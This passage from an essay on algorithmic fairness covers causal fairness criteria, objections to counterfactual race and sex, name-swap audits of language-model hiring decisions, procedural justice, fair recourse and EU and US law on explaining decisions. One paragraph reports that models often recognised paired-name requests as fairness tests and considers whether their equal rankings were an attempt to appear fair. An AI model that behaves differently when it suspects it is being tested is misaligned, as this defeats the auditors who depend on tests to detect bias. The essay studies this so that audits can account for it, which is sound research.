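Plečko and Bareinboim write in the 2024 version that using department choice "might be deemed acceptable". They add that society may be to blame for the incentives that keep women out of some fields, even if the university is not. But the university may share the blame. If a department has a reputation for treating women badly, some women will apply elsewhere, and the department's conduct then affects admissions through the route excused in the analysis. A university can also influence how many places each department offers, which affects how hard it is to get into the fields that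 women choose.

Researchers disagree in the same way about COMPAS. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes a hypothetical court that accepts the spurious effect of race but rejects the direct and indirect effects. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead treats a spurious path as evidence of racial bias in the scores. The 2025 paper also found no direct path from sex to the COMPAS score. It suggests that adding one might make the scores fairer to women if women reoffend less often than men with similar records, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues report.

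The main reply, made in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), is that causal methods make these judgments explicit. Anyone who treats Berkeley's overall gap as proof of unfairness has already judged the route through department choice unfair, while anyone who looks only at rates within departments has judged it fair, and neither has to say so. In a causal diagram, the judgment is a label on a path, so critics can dispute the label and repeat the calculation with another one. They can also divide the path. For example, investigators could ask women why they did not apply to department A, then separate the effect of their interests from the effect of the department's reputation.

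Stating in a causal diagram which routes are unfair is better than leaving that judgment hidden, but it does not show which judgment is right. It also gives an advantage to whoever draws the diagram, because they choose which routes to include. If a university leaves out its departments' reputations, an applicant who was put off by a department's reputation has no path to dispute. People can challenge the judgment only if the university publishes the diagram and lets those affected propose changes.

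## Whether race or sex can be altered in a thought experiment or a test

Dividing the effect of sex into fair and unfair routes assumes that it makes sense to change a person's sex along one route and not another. Counterfactual fairness also assumes that it makes sense to ask how someone would have fared with a different race or sex. Several philosophers and legal scholars reject these assumptions. Their objection also affects how to interpret the most common practical test, in which an auditor changes the name on an application and checks whether the decision changes.

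### The objection from social categories

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that race and sex are not separate from the things that causal models list as their effects. For race, the argument runs as follows:

1. To calculate a counterfactual, an analyst sets race to a new value and leaves the model's other equations unchanged.
2. This makes sense only if race is distinct from the variables it supposedly affects.
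3. Race is a social category, and some of those variables, such as where people live and how others treat them, are part of what it consists of.
4. Changing race while holding those social facts fixed therefore describes no coherent person.
5. So the question of how the person would have fared with a different race has no definite answer.

The first step assumes modularity, which means that each equation in a causal model can change without affecting the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to show how this assumption can fail. Belief in the pope's infallibility is arguably part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of it. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, a modular diagram would imply that Catholicism otherwise stayed the same, when it would have become a different religion.

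They make the same point about sex and mathematics in the Berkeley admissions case. In their view, the expectation that mathematicians will be men is part of what sex means in our society. A calculation that assumes women apply to the mathematics department as often as men, but that the admissions committee still responds to women as it does now, therefore uses a category of sex that no longer exists in the imagined society.

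A defender of causal models could reply that this is ordinary cause and effect. If more women applied, the committee's attitudes might gradually change, and a model with separate variables for each year could represent that change. The reply works if expectations about women and mathematics are an effect of sex, but not if they are part of what sex is. The argument therefore depends mostly on its third step.

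Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the claim that social facts are part of what sex is by asking why we object to sex discrimination in particular. A committee that rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but attached earlobes have no social meaning, and no law protects people who have them. If these people were brought up to avoid mathematics and had worse prospects as a result, there would be a reason to protect them. The example makes it plausible that social facts explain why sex deserves protection, but it is less clear that those facts are part of any one person's sex, since a woman who studies mathematics is still a woman.

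Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass and remain Catholic. They say the problem arises at the level of society, and that individual cases matter to a causal model only as evidence of general relationships. But counterfactual fairness changes one person and leaves the rest of society the same, so the social meaning of race would not change. The objection is stronger against calculations that change a whole group's behaviour, such as calculating the indirect effect of sex on admissions at Berkeley.

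*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing theories of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, Kasirzadeh and Smart argue, it has no meaning apart from the history and injustice that produced it. Only the theory that race is a biological trait lets an analyst change race and nothing else, and they reject that theory as scientifically outdated. They ask designers to state which theory of race they use, whom they consulted, and what they keep the same in the counterfactual.

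Counterfactual fairness lets everything that race affects change along with race, including schooling, grades and address, so their description of it as keeping everything else about a person the same is not quite right. The fourth step of the argument therefore applies more directly to path-specific criteria, which can give one person two levels of schooling at once.

For counterfactual fairness, the harder problem is identifying what remains of the person after all these changes. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, points out that living as a Black man in the United States shaped Eddie Murphy's education, speech and humour. It is hard to say what a white Eddie Murphy would have in common with him.

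When Kusner and colleagues change a person's race in a causal model, they hold background variables fixed, such as a law student's knowledge, but race may have affected that knowledge too. A supporter of causal models would look for a better background variable, while Kohler-Hausmann concludes that the question of what to hold fixed is badly posed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with constitutive ones, which show the social facts that make up a category. Carey and Wu present this as one solution to the problem. Such a diagram could help people debate which practices are discriminatory, but it does not determine whether a lender should approve a particular applicant.

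### Two replies and their costs

Kusner and colleagues reply that an idealized change of race can stand for many specific changes, such as a change in how others perceive a person's race. Researchers can run experiments on some of these specific changes even though they can't change race itself.

A drawback of this reply is that the specific changes can have different effects. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, lists changes to a person's appearance, to how others see them in one setting, and to whether they live in a society with racial disparities. The second might get a job applicant an interview, while the third might have given them a different education. A classifier could be fair with respect to one change and unfair with respect to another, so the phrase "had their race been different" is incomplete until someone specifies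 the change.

Another reply is that race and sex can be causes even if nobody can change them. Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defended this view in 2014 against the statisticians' slogan "no causation without manipulation". *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives similar examples: moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes although nobody can stop them, and being born with two X chromosomes causes lower salaries. What people can change also varies over time. For example, doctors could not always lower a patient's cholesterol.

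This reply gives up experiments as a way to measure the effect. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* agrees that race and sex can be causes, but warns that quantifying their effects requires more care. The reply also doesn't answer Kohler-Hausmann's main objection. She accepts that it would not matter if race could not be changed in practice. She objects that race is not separate from its supposed effects in the way that tectonic plates are clearly separate from the earthquakes they cause.

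### Changing what the decision-maker sees

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers change the decision-maker's perception of a person's race instead of the race itself. For example, prosecutors could read files that are identical except for signs that the defendant is white or Black, and nobody would need to imagine a different life for the defendant. Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to a comic version of this test, a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a banker lends him $50,000 without asking for identification.

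The proposal treats as fixed everything that happened before the decision-maker perceived the person's race. It therefore excludes the effects of earlier discrimination, such as a criminal record that resulted from heavier policing. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that the proposal depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events.

The timing also determines what a researcher may hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit over policing in Alamance County, North Carolina, in which an expert analysed 20,059 traffic stops to estimate whether being Latino affected what happened to drivers after they were stopped. The judge objected that the analysis ignored factors such as how drivers behaved towards the officer. But officers saw that behaviour after noticing the driver's ethnicity, which may have affected how they judged it. Controlling for the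 officers' account of the behaviour could therefore hide the discrimination the expert was looking for.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) apply their objection to the perception of race in a later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They cite evidence that names associated with Black people lead others to form beliefs about a person's class and criminal record. In one experiment, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. If perceiving race includes these beliefs, a researcher who cancels out their influence is no longer measuring the whole effect of perceived race. Deciding which beliefs to cancel out requires a view about what treatment is fair.

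Weinberger gives an example in which the answer depends on what we hold fixed. An employer fires a man for being married to a man. If we change only the employee's sex, we get a woman married to a man, whom the employer would have kept, so the firing depended on sex. If we hold sexual orientation fixed as well, we get a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired. We can't use causal analysis to choose between these comparisons.

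Weinberger nevertheless defends tests that change a signal, which is something that normally varies with race or sex, such as a name. A test for racial discrimination changes the signal to one typical of another race, while the applicant's race and qualifications stay the same. This can work even if race is socially constructed. For example, people value an authentic painting over a perfect copy only because of social convention, yet a seller can test whether authenticity affects the price by describing a genuine painting as a copy.

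Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such tests are valuable evidence of discrimination, but she denies that they isolate the effect of race. She thinks they are convincing because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response.

### The résumé experiment and the flip rate

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known test of this kind in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and randomly gave each résumé a name that people associate with white or Black Americans. They chose the names using birth records and a survey of how people perceived each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately common among Black Americans, because respondents did not see them as Black names.

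Employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with white names, according to figures in Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* The callback rate for white names was about 50% higher. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

An experiment with real employers can estimate only an average effect, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. A classifier can judge the same résumé twice. This makes it possible to calculate the flip rate, which is the share of decisions that change when only the signal of the attribute changes. Suppose an auditor submits n résumés, each once with a white name and once with a Black name. If b of them succeed only with the white name and c succeed only with the Black name, then

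flip rate = (b + c)/n

gap between groups = (b − c)/n

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but all count toward the flip rate, as with the lender that approved women for nurseries and men for building firms.

### Audits of language models

Employers now use large language models to screen applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims that the software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

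Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real job advertisements. The two applicants in each pair differed only in their names, and each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to calling an applicant back. The table gives the results for six of the models. The flip rates are calculated from Gao and colleagues' counts, and a positive gap means the model favoured white names.

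| Model | Callback with white name only | Callback with Black name only | Flip rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.0 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | 543 | 792 | 5.6% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.7 |

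Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured white names. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although two of these results would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men over women, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex differences favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

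Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, possibly because developers changed the later stages of training. But the evidence for the earlier generation comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They also note that its gap of 2.1 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points in Kline and colleagues' experiment. However, GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of applicants, so white names received only about 2% more callbacks than Black names, compared with 50% more in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment.

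The results for GPT-oss-120b show why the flip rate matters. Its racial gap in callbacks was close to zero, but changing the name changed its decision in 11.7% of pairs. Since it called back only 13% of applicants, more than two in five of the white-named applicants it selected would have been rejected under the paired Black name.

This does not prove that race affected so many decisions. Language models can be sensitive to small changes in their input, so replacing one white name with another might also change some decisions. An auditor needs to measure how often this happens. If swaps within a group changed 11% of decisions, most of the 11.7% would reflect instability, which is a fault in a screening tool but is not racial discrimination. If they changed only 2%, the case for a racial effect would be much stronger, even though the gap is near zero.

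### Where the audits disagree

An audit's results depend partly on how closely the prompt resembles a real hiring process. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models that anyone can download. Adding a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates produced racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but failed here.

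The paper's alternative is to find patterns in the model's internal calculations that correspond to race and gender, and neutralize them while the model runs. This typically reduced the differences to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%, while largely preserving the models' performance.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. The requests used 12 basic applications in each area and 40 names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates.

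After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference. Black names had a small advantage of 0.047 points in ratings, but this was too uncertain to count as a finding. Job shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether an earlier finding about charitable aid also held in hiring, lending and medical care. In the earlier study, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in any of the three areas. Their hiring test was precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the earlier study, but their lending and medical care tests were not.

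Vohra and Ravikiran's null result and Gao and colleagues' small gaps may be compatible. Gao and colleagues needed thousands of pairs to detect a 1-point gap in Qwen3.5-397B, which both studies tested. Vohra and Ravikiran's main estimates average five models and use far fewer applications. Both studies used short, artificial prompts, so neither rules out larger differences under the realistic conditions of the 2025 paper.

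Earlier audits disagreed more widely. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes one in which names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice across 42 prompts. In another, with 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. Because these studies used different models, names and tasks, their results cannot show which difference matters.

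An audit's design can also create its own effects. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, which was about as large as any effect of race or sex, or larger. In one part of their study, Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower under some wordings of the instructions. The difference almost disappeared when they compared names on the same applications, because the Black names had happened to appear on weaker ones.

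Models can often identify a request as a test. When the four candidates were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may be due to the otherwise identical applications rather than an attempt to appear fair. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used candidates of varying quality, and the models then described only 2% of requests as fairness tests.

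### What a changed name does not test

Besides race, names suggest a person's age, because they go in and out of fashion, and many also suggest class. Suppose an employer calls back 10% of applicants with white names that sound middle-class, 8% of those with white names that sound working-class, and 7% of those with Black names, which also sound working-class to the employer. The racial gap is 3 percentage points if it includes the effect of the employer's belief about class and 1 point if it doesn't.

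With better-matched names, auditors could answer one of these questions more precisely, but they would still have to decide which one to ask. Someone who thinks employers must not assume that a Black applicant is poor would count all 3 points as discrimination. This is a practical form of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, and auditors can respond by reporting both figures.

A name can also convey too little about race or sex. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether each model associated the names with the intended groups, so a model might appear unbiased because it did not make that association. Models may also react to signs of race elsewhere in the text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone.

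Removing names does not hide a person's background either. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used nine language models to examine 620 résumés without names. It kept the applicants' language skills identical, but the remaining text still revealed their ethnic and cultural background about 76% of the time. If a tester adds a name to such a résumé, the name may suggest one group and the rest of the text another. A small flip rate could then mean that the model inferred the applicant's background from the text and ignored the name.

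The test's most important limit is that it changes only the name on the résumé. Suppose an employer accepts only applicants with at least five years of experience, and a Black applicant has four because racial discrimination kept her out of work for two years. She would still be rejected with a white name on her résumé, because it would still list four years of experience. But if she had been white, she would have had six years and been accepted.

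This employer has a flip rate of zero but violates counterfactual fairness. A flip rate clearly above the rate for swaps within a group is good evidence that the signal influences decisions, but a rate of zero shows only that this signal made no difference to the decisions on the applications tested. Detecting the effect of the applicant's two lost years requires information about why she has less experience, and changing the name on her application cannot provide it.

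## Reasons, appeals and the effort needed to reverse a decision

A rejected applicant can ask why the lender turned her down, dispute a mistake, or try to qualify next time, but she can't resubmit her application under another name and compare the answers. The criteria for judging her options come from research on procedural justice, which began with studies of courts.

### Having a say

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared ways of settling legal disputes and proposed that people consider a procedure fairer when they have more control over it. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) divides this control into process control, which is influence over the evidence and rules, and outcome control, which is the ability to appeal or change the result. An applicant has process control if she can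 add a letter explaining a gap in her income, and outcome control if she can get a rejection overturned. People value having a say partly because it may improve their result and partly because it is a sign of respect.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules for a fair procedure in 1980. A lender could break each of them:

| Rule | Requirement | How a lender could break it |
|---|---|---|
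| Consistency | Treat people alike, now and later | It asks only some applicants for three years of tax returns |
| Bias suppression | Set aside self-interest and prejudice | It pays loan officers a bonus for each rejection |
| Accuracy | Use good information | It relies on a credit file that lists someone else's debt |
| Correctability | Allow people to get wrong decisions changed | It refuses to look again after the applicant corrects the file |
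| Representativeness | Reflect the concerns of everyone affected | It designs its form for employees and never consults the self-employed |
| Ethicality | Respect moral standards | It buys applicants' medical records |

Comparing feature attributions between groups mainly tests consistency, and surveys about features partly address ethicality and representativeness. Neither method shows whether anyone can get a mistake corrected.

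### The criticism that computer scientists narrowed the idea

Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object that machine learning researchers use the legal term "procedural fairness" to mean examining a model's input features. They call this view of the term "narrow and misguided", citing Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' 2018 work on choosing features. They describe procedural justice as an attempt to reach a fair outcome through repeated review and close examination of the institutions that guide human decisions, without defining that outcome in advance. They would therefore ask whether people can contest a lender's decisions and whether the lender took proper care in adopting the model.

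The lender with the wrong credit file illustrates their point. Its model could use only features that everyone accepts and weigh them identically for every applicant, and the rejected applicant could still be unable to get her file corrected.

Popoola and Sheppard trace their fairness measures to the older work of Thibaut and Walker and of the philosopher John Rawls. They require that the criteria for judging people not vary systematically between groups, which is close to Leventhal's consistency rule. They acknowledge that statistical measures can't detect whether some groups find explanations harder to understand and act on.

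*Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) relies on Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, which applies when there is no independent standard for a fair result. In a lottery, for example, any result is fair if the draw was fair. The paper argues that people disagree about what a fair prediction would be, so its method looks for objectionable parts of the process that generates the data and separates them from the rest.

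This is a good reason to examine how a model works, but Rawls's idea also requires people to actually carry out the fair procedure. Inspecting a model can't show whether a bank's staff read appeals or correct files. The measures can test one part of procedural justice, and Xiang and Raji are right that a good score doesn't show that the whole procedure is just.

### Experiments on explanations and control

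Lee and colleagues tested explanations and control with 71 people in 23 groups. Each group divided snacks and drinks using Spliddit, a website that allocates goods according to how much each person says they want them. Participants kept what they received and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 at three points:

1. After they saw the allocation.
2. After they saw an explanation of the algorithm's fairness rules and a table of everyone's preferences and items.
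3. After they had a chance to change the allocation, first individually and then as a group.

The first ratings averaged 5.38 for people's own shares and 4.79 for the group's result. Explaining the rules did not by itself make the allocation seem fairer. The table made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others, who could now see what everyone else had wanted and received. Perceived fairness consistently improved when people could change the allocation, partly because they discovered for themselves that no division would please everyone.

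The evidence for control is weaker than this result suggests. Every group went through the steps in the same order, so the discussion itself may have raised the last ratings. Participants could also move items to people they suited better, so they may have been rating a better result rather than a better procedure. They were also dividing snacks among equals, whereas a bank's applicants can't renegotiate one another's loans.

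In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), 267 people judged a loan approval scenario. Explanations improved their view of the information they received, and a chance to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. Both views contributed to how fair they found the decision overall. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight made a difference, but in experiments on public decisions such as school admissions, people preferred procedures with close human involvement.

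Participants' comments showed that they wanted the lender to consider their personal circumstances and also to treat everyone consistently, which are two of Leventhal's aims and were in conflict here. A lender that hears individual explanations can serve both aims only if it gives similar explanations similar weight.

Explanations and appeals also depend on each other. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that an explanation may not give people a voice in Thibaut and Walker's sense if they cannot contest the decision.

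### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

These experiments measure how fair a decision seems to people, which can differ from how fair it is. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people consider an outcome fairer if they can express an opinion, even when the decision is already final. A lender could exploit this by inviting comments on rejections that it will never reconsider. Conversely, people may distrust a process that is fair by some objective standard if they can't see how it works or hold anyone responsible.

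*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found in an online experiment that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than the effect of learning that the algorithm was strongly biased against some groups. A bank that surveys only customers whose loans it approved will therefore get higher fairness ratings than if it surveyed all applicants.

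Records of which mistakes get corrected are better evidence. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 40 people in each of two groups, and its reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong rejections that people appeal. If 30 people appeal in group 0 and 10 in group 1, the reviewers correct 24 mistakes in group 0 and 8 in group 1. That leaves 16 people wrongly rejected in group 0 and 32 in group 1. The reviewers treated every appeal alike, and the people who appealed may be equally satisfied in both groups, but the procedure works much better for group 0.

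Who gets a say also matters. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes discussions with participants from Kiva, a non-profit website where people fund small loans. Autonomy was a recurring theme, and one participant worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what was fair instead of letting them choose. But this is autonomy for lenders, and if their choices favour some borrowers, giving them more control could make the system less fair to other borrowers.

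### Equal decisions and unequal effort

An applicant whose rejection was correct by the lender's rule has little to gain from an appeal, so recourse matters more to her. Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of yearly income and two points for each $1,000 of savings, and two applicants are both 6 points short. If each earned an extra $1,000 a year, the first would have $1,000 more in savings after two years, while the second, who supports his parents, would have saved none of it.

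A raise of $2,000 would eventually add 2 points for income and 4 for savings to the first applicant's score, which is enough. The second applicant needs a raise of $6,000. Comparing scores or approvals would not show this difference, because both applicants have the same score and get the same decision. A program that treats features as independent would not show it either, because it would keep savings fixed and calculate a $6,000 raise for both.

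To capture such effects, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, define the cost of recourse with a causal model:

r(v) = min_θ c(θ; v), subject to h(v_θ(u)) = 1

Here v is the person's features and protected attribute, θ is a possible action, and c is its cost. The term v_θ(u) describes the same person, with background u, after the action has had all its effects, and h = 1 means approval. The cost of recourse is the lowest cost of any action that leads to approval.

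They define two criteria. Group-level fairness requires the average of r among rejected people to be the same in each group. Individual fairness of recourse requires that each person's cost would be the same had they belonged to another group:

r(v) = r(v_{A←a′}(u)), for every value a′

The lender that approved women only for nurseries and men only for building firms satisfies the group-level criterion if rejected women and rejected men need the same effort, on average, to change their plans. It fails the individual-level criterion because each rejected applicant would have been approved with the same plan if they had been of the other sex.

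Counterfactual fairness doesn't guarantee fair recourse either. Let X be the amount by which an applicant's income exceeds a lender's cutoff, and suppose that

X = (2 − A) × U

where U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $5,000 in both groups. The lender approves everyone with X above 0. Changing a person's group doubles or halves X but never changes its sign, so the decision stays the same and the rule is counterfactually fair. It also approves half of each group. Yet rejected applicants are about $8,000 short of the cutoff on average in group 0 and about $4,000 short in group 1.

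A lender can guarantee individually fair recourse by using only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, provided that the same actions are open to everyone and require the same effort from everyone. This condition fails if, for instance, law or custom keeps women out of the jobs that would raise their incomes.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested several classifiers on artificial data. The table gives results for one dataset in which the features influence one another. All five models are support vector machines, a standard type of classifier.

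| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups' average costs | Largest gap for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all features and the group | 89.5% | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Uses all features but not the group | 89.4% | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| Trained to equalize average distance from approval | 66.8% | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Uses only features the group does not affect | 67.4% | 0.17 | 0 |
| Uses those features and background variables | 89.6% | 0.70 | 0 |

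Leaving out group membership did not help. The last model combined high accuracy with individually fair recourse, but it used the true background variables, which a real lender would have to infer.

That model also has the largest gap between groups, 0.70, which is odd. The background variables in these data are independent of the group, so if each person would need the same effort in either group, the group averages should match. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared only 50 rejected people from each group, so this gap is probably due to chance, and the smaller gaps in that column may be as well.

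They also examined the Adult data with a model that did not use sex, age or nationality. For one person, they calculated the least effort needed to get a favourable prediction under different values of these attributes. If this person were a young American man, he would need a professional degree, an effort of 6.2 on their scale, whereas a different nationality would require him to become self-employed and work 92 hours a week, an effort of 64.2. These figures depend on an assumed causal diagram, and working 92 hours a week is not a reasonable recommendation.

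Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that changing people's circumstances may be a better remedy for such gaps than changing the classifier. Governments could, for example, offer subsidies or tax breaks to a particular group. With an extra $4,000 a year, the applicant who supports his parents would need a raise of $2,000, the same as the other applicant. A bank can't arrange such support alone, but it could publish the gap.

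### Offering both groups workable options

*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier as it is and looks for a short list of changes that serves both groups. It uses two main standards. Equal effectiveness requires that similar shares of each group can obtain approval by making a change on the list. Equal choice of recourse requires that each group has the same number of options that work for most of its members, defined as 60% or more.

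Suppose a lender rejects 100 people in each group and suggests either paying off a $500 credit card balance or staying two more years in the same job. Paying off the card works for 70 people in group 0 and 40 in group 1, and staying in the job works for everyone else. Both standards are met, because everyone has a route to approval and each group has one option that works for at least 60% of its members. However, most of group 0 needs $500, while most of group 1 needs two years. The standards should therefore be used with a measure of the effort each change takes. Ezzeddine and colleagues also try to keep each change small.

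The program learns by trial and error and is rewarded for lists that help many people, treat the groups alike and require small changes. The table shows the percentage of each group that received a favourable prediction when the same list was used for the whole dataset.

| Aim | Alzheimer's (by gender) | Adult (by race) | SSL, a criminal justice risk score (by gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person picks the best option | 87 and 83 | 100 and 100 | 98 and 94 |
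| One option for everybody | 76 and 79 | 100 and 100 | 98 and 94 |
| Equal number of options | 61.6 and 61.1 | 97.5 and 98.5 | 98 and 92 |
| Individual choice and equal options | 85 and 86 | 99 and 100 | 98 and 92 |

The gaps between groups were small, and combining the aims was only slightly worse than letting each person choose. Both groups had the same number of workable options in every test.

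People may not be able to act on these options. In the SSL data, one of the features the program may change is a person's age at their latest arrest, which nobody can lower and only another arrest would raise. In the Alzheimer's data, the program may raise someone's score on a test of mental ability, but a better score would reflect better health, not cause it. The method also measures the size of a change without a causal model, so it would miss, for example, the effect of a pay raise on savings.

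### Legal rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

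The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) ruling explains what this information must include. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it supplied suggested her credit was good.

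The Court held on 27 February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be clear enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is sufficient. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to telling an applicant how much more income she needs.

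Companies can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The right to this information can still be slow to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law, more than five years before the Court's ruling.

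The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Under Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, people can ask for the main elements of a decision and the role that a high-risk AI system played in it. Credit scoring is listed as a high-risk use. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

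The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed those rules, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The European Commission had proposed to start them once technical standards were ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed requirements but depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so lenders and applicants could disagree about whether it already applies. The GDPR rights do not depend on these dates.

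### Notices of adverse credit decisions in the United States

American law gives credit applicants a right to reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must generally tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors.

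These laws help people correct false information, but they do not give applicants a general right to have a person reconsider the decision. A notice also does not have to state how large a change would lead to approval. The applicant who needs another $2,000 a year in income and the one who needs another $6,000 could both receive the reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

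## What the criteria cost in causal knowledge, data and computing time

A lender can calculate approval rates from its decisions and each applicant's group. Most process-based criteria need more, such as a causal model, pairs of similar people from different groups, or thousands of extra runs of the classifier. Extra runs are the easiest to obtain because a lender can buy computing time, but it can't observe how the same applicant would have fared in another group.

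### Different equations for the same data

*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) explains what knowledge different kinds of question require. Observed frequencies are enough to predict who will repay a loan. Predicting the effect of a new policy also requires a causal diagram, and working out what would have happened to one applicant requires the structural equations as well.

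Data aren't enough to determine which equations are right. Suppose 60% of applicants in group 0 and 40% in group 1 attend a good school. Good schools provide both academic preparation and test coaching, and other schools provide neither. A college admits all applicants who have had both, and no others, so its admission rates are also 60% for group 0 and 40% for group 1. The table gives three models of who attends a good school. In each, the background variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of the group.

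| Model | Good school in group 0 if | Good school in group 1 if | Rejected in group 1, admitted if in group 0 | Admitted in group 1, rejected if in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | U ≤ 0.6 | U ≤ 0.4 | 20 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
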